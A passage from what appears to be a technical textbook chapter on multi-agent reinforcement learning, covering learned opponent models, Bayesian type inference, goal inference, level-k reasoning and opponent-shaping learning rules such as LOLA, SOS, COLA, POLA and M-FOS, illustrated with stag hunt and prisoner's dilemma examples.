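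## Learned models of other agents' actions, goals and types

Before play begins, each leader in COSTAL learns a function that predicts another player's response from the leader's own action alone. In a game played on a map over many steps, the function needs much more input, because the clues to another agent's behaviour are spread through a long history. Researchers call such functions opponent models, even when the other agent is a partner, because much of the early work was on games like chess. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes part of the observed history as input and predicts something about another agent, such as its next action, its goal or whether it plays aggressively.

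The agent then has to turn the prediction into an action. It can calculate the expected payoff of each of its actions, as joint-action learners do, or use a policy prepared in advance for that type of opponent. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is often a neural network that receives the prediction as an extra input. Training determines how the network uses this input, and the network may learn to ignore it.

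### Predicting the next action

Let h_t be the history before round t and a_t the action that the other agent then takes. A network with parameters φ outputs a probability p_φ(a | h_t) for every action a, and training minimises

L(φ) = − Σ log p_φ(a_t | h_t),

where the sum runs over the recorded rounds. The loss is large when the network gave a low probability to what the other agent did.

A network with no inputs that had to give the same probabilities in every round would minimize the loss by giving the observed action frequencies. Fictitious play without initial weights is therefore a special case of this approach. Suppose a hunter chooses stag and hare at random for 100 days, and her partner plays tit-for-tat. The frequencies show only that he hunts stag about half the time. A network that also takes her previous action as an input learns that he copies it, and can then predict his actions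 perfectly.

But if she hunts hare on all 100 days, the network gets no data on how he responds when she hunts stag, so its prediction for that case depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

### Compressing a policy into a vector

A forecast of the next action may not be enough to plan several steps ahead, so many systems summarise the other agent's policy as a list of numbers, called an embedding. An encoder network maps the agent's own observations so far to the embedding z, and the agent's policy receives z along with the current observation. During training, a decoder network predicts something about the other agent from z, and both networks are updated to reduce the prediction error. The decoder is not needed after training.

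*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) traces how learned models of other agents developed. DRON (2016) combined several value networks for different opponent strategies, but relied on hand-crafted descriptions of the opponent. Machine theory of mind (2018) gave each agent two embeddings, one for its lasting character and one for its current state of mind. LIAM (2021) learned to reconstruct the opponent's actions and observations from the agent's own, so it needed the opponent's data only during training. A policy with memory can also learn to make such inferences without a separate model.

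Each of these designs fixes in advance what the embedding should predict. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that the best choice depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next action matters, while in chess it helps to predict positions several moves ahead. Their system, MIX, separately trains four encoders, one each for predicting the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game, and the agent's own future rewards. Another network, trained together with the policy, sets the weight of each encoder.

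In Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a hand lasts two or three steps, MIX and LIAM did best. In a chase game where the agent saw only part of the scene, a method that predicts future states did worse in one setting than an agent with no opponent model. The same method matched MIX in some versions of a food-collecting game. Each of MIX's encoders, used alone, did poorly in at least one game. The differences between methods generally grew as the opponents became more varied, which makes sense because there is little to infer if all opponents play alike. The opponents' policies were fixed, so these experiments don't test how well the models adapt to an opponent that is learning.

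An embedding that is good for one purpose may be worse for another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, compared several kinds in Kuhn poker and in Leduc poker, a slightly larger game. One encoder learned to give similar embeddings to two recordings of the same policy against different opponents, and different embeddings to recordings of different policies. Given five recordings of each of 500 policies, a simple classifier using these embeddings matched new recordings to the right policy 48% of the time in Kuhn poker and 58% in Leduc, compared with 0.2% by chance. With an older encoder, trained partly to imitate the recorded actions, the figures were 26% and 39%. But the older encoder was better for predicting how much one policy would win from another. In Leduc it reduced the prediction error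 by 19%, compared with 9% for the first encoder.

Turning an embedding into a good response is harder still. Wang and colleagues trained a network to play against any policy, given that policy's embedding. In Leduc it earned 0.26 on average, compared with 0.08 when it received random embeddings, but exact best responses would have earned 0.92.

### Choosing among known types

It can take many observations to learn a model from scratch. An agent that already has a list of plausible behaviours only needs to work out which one it is facing. Each entry on the list, called a type, is a complete policy that gives action probabilities after any history. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, study agents that weigh the types by Bayes' rule:

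Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(H | θ′)

Here P(θ) is the prior probability of type θ, and the sum runs over all types θ′ on the list. The likelihood L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities, under type θ, of each action the other agent took in the history H.

Suppose a hunter thinks her partner could be one of three types. A stag hunter hunts stag on 90% of days, a hare hunter hunts hare on 90% of days, and a copier repeats the hunter's previous action on 90% of days. The hunter hunted hare yesterday, and hunts stag today and tomorrow. Her partner hunts hare today and stag tomorrow.

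| Type | Prior | Probability of hare on day 1 | Belief after day 1 | Probability of stag on day 2 | Belief after day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Hare hunter | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Copier | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

She now expects him to hunt stag on the third day with probability 0.83, which is enough to make stag the better choice. Two observations were enough because she hunted stag on the first day. If she had hunted hare, she couldn't have told the hare hunter from the copier, because both would have hunted hare on the second day. The algorithm that Albrecht and colleagues study plans through possible future histories and updates its beliefs along each one, so an action's estimated value depends partly on what it would reveal. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

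Now suppose the partner is a copier but the hunter's list contains only the stag hunter and the hare hunter, with equal priors. She expects stag half the time, so she hunts hare, and he mostly copies her. Every hare he hunts multiplies the odds in favour of "hare hunter" by 9, so after three in a row they are 729 to 1. This conclusion is false but fits the evidence, because as long as she hunts hare, a copier hunts stag on 10% of days, exactly as a hare hunter would.

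The outcome depends on her prior. If she had started out 90% sure that he was a stag hunter, and he had hunted stag on the first day, she would have hunted stag and he would have copied her. In about 99% of such cases they keep hunting stag forever, and she becomes convinced of a different falsehood, that he is a stag hunter.

Albrecht and colleagues give an example of an even more persistent error. An agent has to choose the same action as another player, who plays left, right, left, right, and so on. The only type the agent considers plays right, left, right, left. The agent therefore chooses the wrong action every time but expects the next attempt to succeed. One remedy is to add a type that learns from observed play, like the action predictors above, because its predictions improve until it outweighs the others. Another is to test statistically whether the observed actions could plausibly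 have come from the favoured type. Bayes' rule alone can't do this, because it only compares the types with each other.

*Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) makes types more flexible by giving each one parameters that the agent estimates during play, but still assumes that the true type is among those the agent considers. Game theorists call the corresponding condition on a prior a grain of truth. In practice, a close match may be enough, since Albrecht and Stone describe experiments on a pursuit game in which an agent did well knowing only types sufficiently similar to the true ones.

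An agent's prior over types can affect its payoffs for a long time, even when the true type is on its list. Albrecht and colleagues ran their algorithm on 78 small games with ten types, one of which was always correct. It often identified the right type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. Its long-run payoffs still depended on the prior, because the prior influenced its first actions and the other player adapted to those. Looking further ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it.

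The standard formula also fails if the partner changes type. If one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner switches between them at random, both types soon have a likelihood of zero. Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them fixes this case but causes errors in others. For example, if a partner always plays A, a type that chooses between A and B at random never gets less than a third of the weight.

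Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, let the agent revise the types themselves as it plays. They tested this in twelve games with three actions per player, against opponents that changed their behaviour at least every 200 rounds or so. They measured how much less the agent earned than a best response would have in the 100 rounds after each change. The total loss averaged 163, compared with 208 for a method that allowed for switching but kept its types fixed. Yet the method with fixed types predicted the opponents' actions better over the same rounds. The two methods acted differently, so their data differed too, which makes it hard to tell what caused these results.

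More accurate predictions need not lead to higher payoffs, because a prediction error lowers an agent's payoff only if it changes the agent's choice. For example, a hunter who overestimates how often her partner hunts stag still chooses correctly if hunting stag is the better choice anyway. In one test, Shukla and colleagues shifted the opponents' behaviour by a small, medium or large amount. Small shifts changed the best response in 5 of 36 cases, and large ones in 26.

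### Inferring a goal

Knowing an agent's goal can help predict its actions in situations nobody has observed, provided the agent pursues the goal sensibly. Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Ramírez and Geffner that scores each possible goal by how much of a detour the observed actions would be on the way to it. Suppose the stag is six steps north of a hunter and the hares are six steps east. The hunter takes two steps north, which is on the shortest route to the stag but would add four steps to the trip to the hares. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and each extra step halves a goal's likelihood, the probability that he is after the stag is now 94%.

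Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested a neural version of goal inference in a competitive foraging game. Two agents collect food on an 11 × 11 grid. A piece is worth 1 to the agent that reaches it first, or 0.5 to each if they arrive together. The agents can see two cells away in thick fog and five in thin fog, but can't see through walls. One map has five pieces close together, and the other has seven spread out behind walls. Both maps are symmetric, so the value of the game to each player is half the food, or 2.5 pieces on the first map and 3.5 on the second.

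The opponent model reads up to 50 past observations and outputs a heatmap, which gives the probability that the opponent is heading for each cell. To get training labels, Petran and Edelkamp work backwards through each finished game. Whenever the opponent reached some food, that cell becomes the correct answer for the steps leading up to it. If the opponent reached no more food before the end, its final position serves instead. They spread each label over the neighbouring cells, so that near misses cost less. If G(c) is the resulting probability for cell c and Ĝ(c) is the model's, the training loss is

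L = Σ G(c) [log G(c) − log Ĝ(c)].

The heatmap then becomes an extra layer of the map given to the agent's Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table in Q-learning. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the opponent model on recorded games first, because otherwise the early heatmaps were little better than noise and the Q-network learned to ignore them permanently.

The baseline was the same Q-network without the heatmap. Both agents trained against a greedy opponent that heads for what it believes is the nearest food and gives up on it when it believes the learner is closer. On the map with scattered food, the agent with the opponent model recovered 95% of the game value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, while the baseline recovered 77% and 88%. These figures are for training with three-step returns, where each update uses the rewards of the next three steps instead of one. The table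 shows how many more pieces of food the agent with the model collected than the baseline, and how the results changed when Petran and Edelkamp blanked the heatmap after training.

| Opponent | Fog | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager, used in training | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager, used in training | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Forager new to the learner | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
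| Forager new to the learner | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The new forager picks a random piece of food and pursues it until it is gone. The advantage against this forager is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the opponent model's recorded games included this kind of forager, and only the Q-network was trained without it. Each setting also had only three training runs, and in thick fog the advantage varied between runs by about as much as its average size.

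The tracker sees the whole map. It goes to the food nearest the learner, among the food it can reach before the learner does, and waits there. Petran and Edelkamp say the advantage is lost because a tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows, whereas a forager's path tells the learner something new, namely which food the forager wants.

Blanking the heatmap removed the whole advantage in five of the six cases, so the agent was using the model's output when it chose its actions. With one-step returns, much of the model's benefit came from making training more stable. The baseline often trained badly, and all three of its runs in thin fog on the scattered map ended below half the game value. The agent with the model never collapsed, and it kept an advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 pieces even with the heatmap blanked.

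It's less clear that the benefit came from inferring goals. The heatmap summarises 50 past observations that the baseline doesn't receive, so some of the benefit could come from memory. Each agent was tested against the greedy forager. When both agents also received a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the model's average advantage over the baseline fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, partly because the agent with the model did worse. In thick fog, the advantage fell only from 0.90 to 0.60. The paper also acknowledges a flaw in the blanking test. The network never received a blank heatmap in training, so blanking it may hurt performance more than the loss of information alone would.

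On the map with closely packed food, the model made little difference once the baseline trained successfully, because an agent that loses a race for one piece soon finds another. All the opponents followed fixed rules. In preliminary experiments on a version of the game without fog, Petran and Edelkamp couldn't get training to converge when both sides were learning.

### When the other agent is predicting too

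If the other agent also has a model, predicting its action requires guessing what it expects. Level-k reasoning stops this regress at a fixed depth. Suppose a large group of people each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to do this and names 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and names 22.2, and a level-3 player names 14.8. As the level rises, the numbers approach 0, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

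In cognitive hierarchy models, a player at level k instead expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Albrecht and Stone report that Camerer and colleagues fitted such a model to a large set of data on human play and found an average level of 1.5. With that average, a level-2 player in the guessing game expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, and guesses 26.7. If the whole group follows the model, the average guess is about 33.5 and the winning number is 22.3. A level-1 player guesses 11 too high because she underestimates the others' levels, while a player who chooses the equilibrium guesses 22 too low.

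In the stag hunt, the assumption about how level-0 hunters play determines which equilibrium is selected, and reasoning beyond level 1 doesn't change the result. If level-0 hunters choose at random, a level-1 hunter's best response is hare, and every higher level responds to hare with hare. We defined the risk-dominant action as the best response to a random opponent, so this kind of reasoning, when level 0 plays at random, always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in a symmetric two-action game. If level-0 hunters instead chose stag 80% of the time, every higher level would hunt stag.

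Misjudging depth can also prevent coordination. Suppose two players want to choose the same label, A or B, and have just failed to match. Each will switch if it expects the other to repeat its last choice, and stay put if it expects the other to switch. If only one switches, they will match in the next round. But if both keep switching, they will swap labels forever, and if both keep staying put, they will never match. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports both patterns among agents built on language models, including pairs that stayed put because each agent was waiting for the other to change.

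An agent that doesn't know how deeply another agent reasons can try to infer this. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent can't see the state directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends this idea to the interactive POMDP, in which the agent also keeps probabilities for different models of the other agent. Some models are plain rules that map histories to actions, and *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives fictitious play as an example. Others are themselves interactive POMDPs, which include the other agent's beliefs about the first agent.

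After each round, the agent updates these beliefs in three steps:

1. It solves each model to find out what the other agent would have done if that model were correct.
2. It gives more weight to the models that fit what it observed.
3. It works out what the other agent would now believe under each model, given what that agent is likely to have seen.

The third step takes a lot of computation because the other agent's beliefs may include models of the first agent, which need updating too. If every model contains ten models of the other side, there are 1,000 to solve at the third level down. Researchers therefore fix a maximum depth, and at the bottom level the agent treats the other's actions as random noise. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation further in games where everyone can see the state. It uses one model per level, so computation grows in proportion to the depth.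 Deeper reasoning may not help much anyway. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments by de Weerd and colleagues with rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, in which reasoning more than two levels deep brought no significant benefit.

### Reading the other agent's policy

*Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) spells out the assumption behind interactive POMDPs that agents can't observe each other's models directly. If they could, they wouldn't need to infer anything from past actions. But reading another agent's policy directly isn't practical with neural networks, because a policy may have millions of parameters, and very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues compressed the raw parameters of poker policies into embeddings, the embeddings predicted payoffs no better than guessing the average.

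*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* avoids this problem by writing policies as ordinary computer code, which language models can read. The idea builds on Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 concept of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player always does better by defecting, two such programs can cooperate even in a single round, for example if each cooperates only when the other is identical to itself. A less strict program, called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. This sounds circular when FairBot plays a copy of itself, but a theorem in logic shows that the two copies cooperate.

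Being able to read the partner's program doesn't settle which program a hunter should write. If both hunters submit "always hunt hare", neither gains by changing. The same is true if both submit "hunt stag if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise hunt hare". Reading each other's code in fact adds equilibria, because under the folk theorem for program games, players can sustain in a single round roughly the same range of payoffs that patient players can sustain in a repeated game.

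The learning algorithm in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* improves two agents' programs in turn. A language model reads one agent's code and writes a program for the other agent to use against it. The algorithm runs the new program and passes any error messages and the results of play back to the language model, which revises the code. The algorithm returns the pair of programs that had the highest total payoff at any point, an explicit rule for choosing among outcomes that doesn't involve prediction.

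The agents found the best outcome almost immediately in both the climbing game and the penalty game. In the penalty game, exact best responses would also have reached it, unless the agents started from a program that played B. In the climbing game, exact best responses would have reached it only from a program that played A. From B or C, the agents would have got stuck at a payoff of 7, like Claus and Boutilier's learners. The language model's prompt described the game, so the model probably aimed for the best joint outcome from the start, much as Pareto actor-critic does by design.

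Results were less stable in a foraging game where the two agents had to pick up each piece of food together. Some programs crashed, and performance fell in the later stages, so the algorithm returned a pair from the 16th step.

The paper justifies full access to each other's code mainly for cooperative games, where nobody has a reason to deceive. If the players' interests conflict, the outcome may depend on who commits first. In Chicken, if one driver's program always stays on course, the other driver's best response is to swerve, so each driver wants to be the one whose program the other has to read. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff doesn't settle which driver that should be, because the payoffs add up to 9 in both equilibria.

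## Learning rules that anticipate how others will learn

An agent that can read its partner's policy knows what the partner will do now, but if the partner is still learning, that policy will soon change, and the agent's own behaviour affects how it changes. For example, a stag hunter who hunts stag at a loss for eleven days can get a partner who uses fictitious play to hunt stag too. Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent chooses actions or updates for their effect on how another agent learns. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes it as manipulating the other player's learning.

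### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most research on shaping uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| Payoff to one player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Defects | 0 | −2 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round, both players therefore defect and earn −2, although both would earn −1 by cooperating. The repeated game has many equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In another, two patient players both use tit-for-tat, because cooperating against tit-for-tat loses a player 1 point now but gains 2 in the next round.

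A policy that remembers one round has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four combinations of actions in the previous round. Two agents that adjust these probabilities by ordinary policy gradients usually end up defecting all the time. Their policies are random at first, so neither responds much to what the other does. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and does little to make the other agent cooperate later, so both learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate.

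### Differentiating through the other agent's next step

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, a learning rule that takes the other agent's learning into account. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, or naive learner, treats the other agent's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after the other agent takes one gradient step.

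Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns, and suppose that each policy has a single parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. Agent 1 works out its update in three steps:

1. It predicts that agent 2 will take an ordinary gradient step, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is agent 2's step size.
2. It estimates its own return after that step as V₁ + Δθ₂ ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. It differentiates this estimate with respect to θ₁, allowing for the fact that Δθ₂ also depends on θ₁.

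The result is

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term in agent 1's update is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the prediction term, adapts agent 1's policy to the policy agent 2 is moving toward. The third, the shaping term, is large when agent 1's policy strongly affects agent 2's incentives and agent 2's policy strongly affects agent 1's return. Foerster and colleagues left out the prediction term to concentrate on shaping.

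In the stag hunt, θ₁ and θ₂ are the hunters' probabilities of hunting stag. Hunter 1's ordinary gradient is 4θ₂ − 3, and her shaping term is 16ηθ₁. If η is 0.1 and both hunters start at 0.6, the ordinary gradient is −0.6, so naive learners move towards hare. The shaping term adds 0.96, which makes the total gradient 0.36, so LOLA agents move towards stag.

If both hunters use LOLA and take small steps, they reach stag from 43% of starting pairs, compared with 12.5% for naive learners. If they use the prediction term without the shaping term, the share stays at 12.5%. In this game, anticipating the partner's next step doesn't help unless the hunter also tries to influence it. Each LOLA hunter wrongly expects her partner to take an ordinary gradient step, but this mistake leads both to the better equilibrium.

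In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term favours reciprocity. If an agent becomes more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates, the partner has more reason to cooperate, and the partner's cooperation is worth 2 points a round to the agent.

Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs of each kind. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost the payoff for constant defection. LOLA pairs that calculated their returns exactly averaged −1.06, and 81% of their play was consistent with tit-for-tat. LOLA pairs that estimated their returns from sampled games averaged −1.17. When a LOLA agent was paired with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54, so both did better than naive learners paired with each other.

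The paper also tested a second-order version that models its partner as a LOLA learner. Against a LOLA agent, this more accurate model of the partner's learning lowered the agent's payoff to −1.17, compared with −1.04 for an ordinary LOLA agent.

The larger test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time if they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% if they had to infer each other's policies from behaviour.

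### Two riders who each expect the other to ease off

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner, and this error isn't always as helpful as it is in the stag hunt. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. They pedal with forces x and y, and each tries to minimise a loss, which is (x + y)² − 2x for one rider and (x + y)² − 2y for the other. The squared term penalises them for working against each other, and the linear term reflects that each finds it easier to pedal forwards.

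Naive learners settle where x + y = 1. Neither can gain there by changing alone, and their losses add up to zero. A LOLA rider at this point still expects to gain by pushing harder, because she predicts that the other rider will ease off in response. Both riders therefore push harder, and neither eases off. With a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9 each. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

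The shaping term causes the problem because it doesn't vanish at the equilibrium. The LookAhead rule drops this term and keeps the prediction term. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges to any stable resting point it starts close to, if its steps are small enough. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Their own method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, recalculated at every update. It keeps p small enough that the whole update stays within 90 degrees of LookAhead's direction, and shrinks p towards zero as the ordinary gradients shrink. SOS has the same local guarantee as LookAhead. It matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and brought the average loss in the tandem game back to zero.

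### Agents with correct expectations about each other's learning

SOS limits the harm from assuming a naive partner but still makes that assumption. An agent could instead expect a LOLA partner, or a partner who expects a LOLA partner, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that this sequence doesn't always converge. On the tandem game with a step size of 1, the updates roughly double in size at each level.

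COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids the regress by looking directly for two learning rules that fit each other. If L₁ is agent 1's loss and α is the step size, agent 1's update f₁ should satisfy

f₁ = −α ∂L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁,

and agent 2's update f₂ should satisfy the matching equation. COLA trains a neural network for each update until both equations hold as closely as possible. This requires full access to both agents' payoffs and parameters.

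Willi and colleagues prove that agents with consistent expectations can still leave an equilibrium, although earlier work had suggested that LOLA's arrogance came from its false assumption about the partner. On the tandem with a step size of 0.1, one consistent pair of rules settles at x + y ≈ 1.17, which is closer to 1 than LOLA's 4/3 but still too high. Each rider correctly predicts how the other will respond but still pushes harder to influence that response.

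In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depended on the look-ahead rate, the step size an agent expects the other to use. At a rate of 0.03, agents trained with every method, including COLA and LOLA, learned to defect. At a rate of 1, COLA agents received close to the cooperative payoff by playing a noisy version of tit-for-tat. In Chicken, agents trained with SOS or the usual approximate form of LOLA crashed at high look-ahead rates, while COLA agents swerved.

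### The same behaviour with different parameters

A predicted gradient step also depends on how the agent represents its partner's policy. Suppose a hunter predicts how far one gradient step will move her partner's probability p of hunting stag. If the partner's parameter is p itself, the predicted change in p is the same at 0.95 as at 0.5. If the parameter is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the change is about 28 times smaller at 0.95 than at 0.5. The shaping terms therefore differ between the two representations even when the partner's current behavior is the same.

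Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the way a policy is parameterised can change which equilibrium LOLA reaches. LOLA learned tit-for-tat when the policies were simple tables of probabilities, but often learned to defect when neural networks produced the probabilities. Even two networks that behaved identically received very different updates. This is a particular problem for opponent modelling, because watching a partner's actions doesn't reveal which parameters produced them.

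Their method, POLA, measures changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. Agent 1 chooses the new policy π₁′ that minimises

L₁(π₁′, π₂′) + β D(π₁, π₁′),

where D measures how differently the old and new policies behave, and β sets the penalty for changing. The policy π₂′ is what agent 2 would choose in response to π₁′ by a similar calculation, but without trying to shape agent 1 in return. Two agents that behave identically then receive updates that make them behave identically again, as long as the calculation has a single solution.

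Solving POLA's optimization problem exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximated the solution with repeated gradient steps. Agents trained this way learned to reciprocate more reliably than LOLA agents, including when they had to infer each other's policies. POLA still requires the other agent's payoffs and an assumption about how that agent learns.

### Shaping without a formula for the other's update

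These rules also look only one or a few updates ahead, and the second derivatives they use are noisy when agents estimate them from samples. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoid both problems by treating shaping as a game in its own right. Their method, M-FOS, repeats the following steps:

1. The M-FOS agent sees both agents' current policies, or a record of recent play, and chooses its policy for the next episode.
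2. The two agents play the episode, such as a full iterated prisoner's dilemma.
3. The other agent updates its policy by whatever rule it uses.

After perhaps 100 repetitions, the M-FOS agent's reward is its total payoff over all the episodes. The other agent's learning is part of the environment, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can discover how to steer that learning, even if this lowers the M-FOS agent's payoff in the early episodes. But the M-FOS agent needs to train against many complete learning runs of the other agent.

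Two M-FOS agents that train together face another game with several equilibria, so the result depends on where they start. Lu and colleagues adapted a procedure from Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection. In the original procedure, players start from a common guess about each other and adjust until they reach an equilibrium. In the adapted version, each agent first trains only against naive learners, then plays the other M-FOS agent more and more often. The pairs learned to cooperate, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) compares their play to tit-for-tat.

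Advantage alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, builds reciprocity into the learning signal. Many policy-gradient methods weight each action by its advantage, or how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the modified advantage for agent i at time t as

Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [ Σₖ γ^(t−k) Aᵢ(k) ] Aⱼ(t),

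where j runs over the other agents, k runs over earlier times, and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum in square brackets is positive if play has gone better than usual for agent i so far. The rule then favours actions that benefit the others, and if the sum is negative, it favours actions that harm them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other 2. Counting only these immediate effects, the rule favours cooperation when βγ times the sum is above one half.

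Duque and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to influencing the other agents through their estimated action values. The rule can handle more than two agents, but it needs estimates of how the others are doing. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the rule's result for the prisoner's dilemma and failed in all six runs. They had to rebuild the experiment because its code wasn't available, so their reconstruction may be at fault.

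### Steering learners into a better basin

Most of these experiments measure success by final payoffs. Shcherbinin and colleagues instead study whether shaping makes learners more likely to enter the basin of attraction of a chosen equilibrium, such as joint stag hunting. They use Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues developed in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. It differentiates through several future updates of every agent, and its update can be written as

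v + λ (M_own + M_peer).

Here v contains the agents' ordinary policy gradients, and λ sets the strength of shaping. The own-learning correction, M_own, accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction, M_peer, accounts for how that policy affects the other agents' later updates.

At a Nash equilibrium, the own-learning correction is zero because a small change in an agent's own policy wouldn't raise its return. A change in another agent's policy still could, so the peer-learning correction usually isn't zero. This is why the tandem riders keep pushing at the equilibrium. The peer-learning correction therefore moves the point where learning stops, by a distance roughly proportional to λ when λ is small.

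Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that shaping can also enlarge the region from which learning is guaranteed to converge. Their result requires an alignment condition, which is that the correction pulls policies together from every direction near the target equilibrium. Formally, if J is the matrix of derivatives of the correction at the target, every eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 must be negative. If the ordinary gradients pull with strength μ and the correction with strength μ_M, the radius of the guaranteed region is roughly proportional to μ + λμ_M.

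The enlarged region surrounds the shifted resting point, which generally isn't an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose shaping first and then reducing λ to zero. If the agents have entered the target's region by then, ordinary policy gradients bring them to the original equilibrium.

In a stag hunt with a grid of 441 starting points, the share that led to joint stag hunting rose from 27.0% with ordinary policy gradients to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. Every starting point that succeeded with ordinary policy gradients also succeeded with Meta-MAPG. A separate test removed one correction at a time, with 100 runs per method in each game.

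| Update | Runs reaching cooperation, stag hunt | Runs reaching cooperation, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| With both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning correction accounts for the whole gain in the stag hunt and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the difference between 32% and 37% could be chance. Larger updates don't explain the result, because the stag hunt figure stayed at 27.2% when Shcherbinin and colleagues scaled the ordinary updates up to the size of Meta-MAPG's. Stronger shaping at λ = 5 raised the share of starting points leading to stag to 62.8%. They didn't measure the alignment condition, but the first correction pointed close to the direction of joint stag, with an average cosine of 0.83.

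Fading out the shaping correction made no detectable difference. In 80 runs of the stag hunt, 41.25% succeeded with constant shaping and 42.5% with fading. But this game can't really test whether fading is needed, because at joint stag both hunters already choose stag with certainty and shaping can't push them any further.

The results were much weaker with neural networks. In a version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks on opposite sides of a counter must make soup together. Agents with only the peer-learning correction had an average return of 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners and 2.71 for full Meta-MAPG. But one run with a return of 117 accounts for nearly all of the 4.77, and the median was zero for every method. Turning shaping off at a fixed time failed in all 25 runs. Three other cooperative tasks showed no clear difference between methods, and in a neural version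 of the prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in mutual defection.

### Cooperation or extortion

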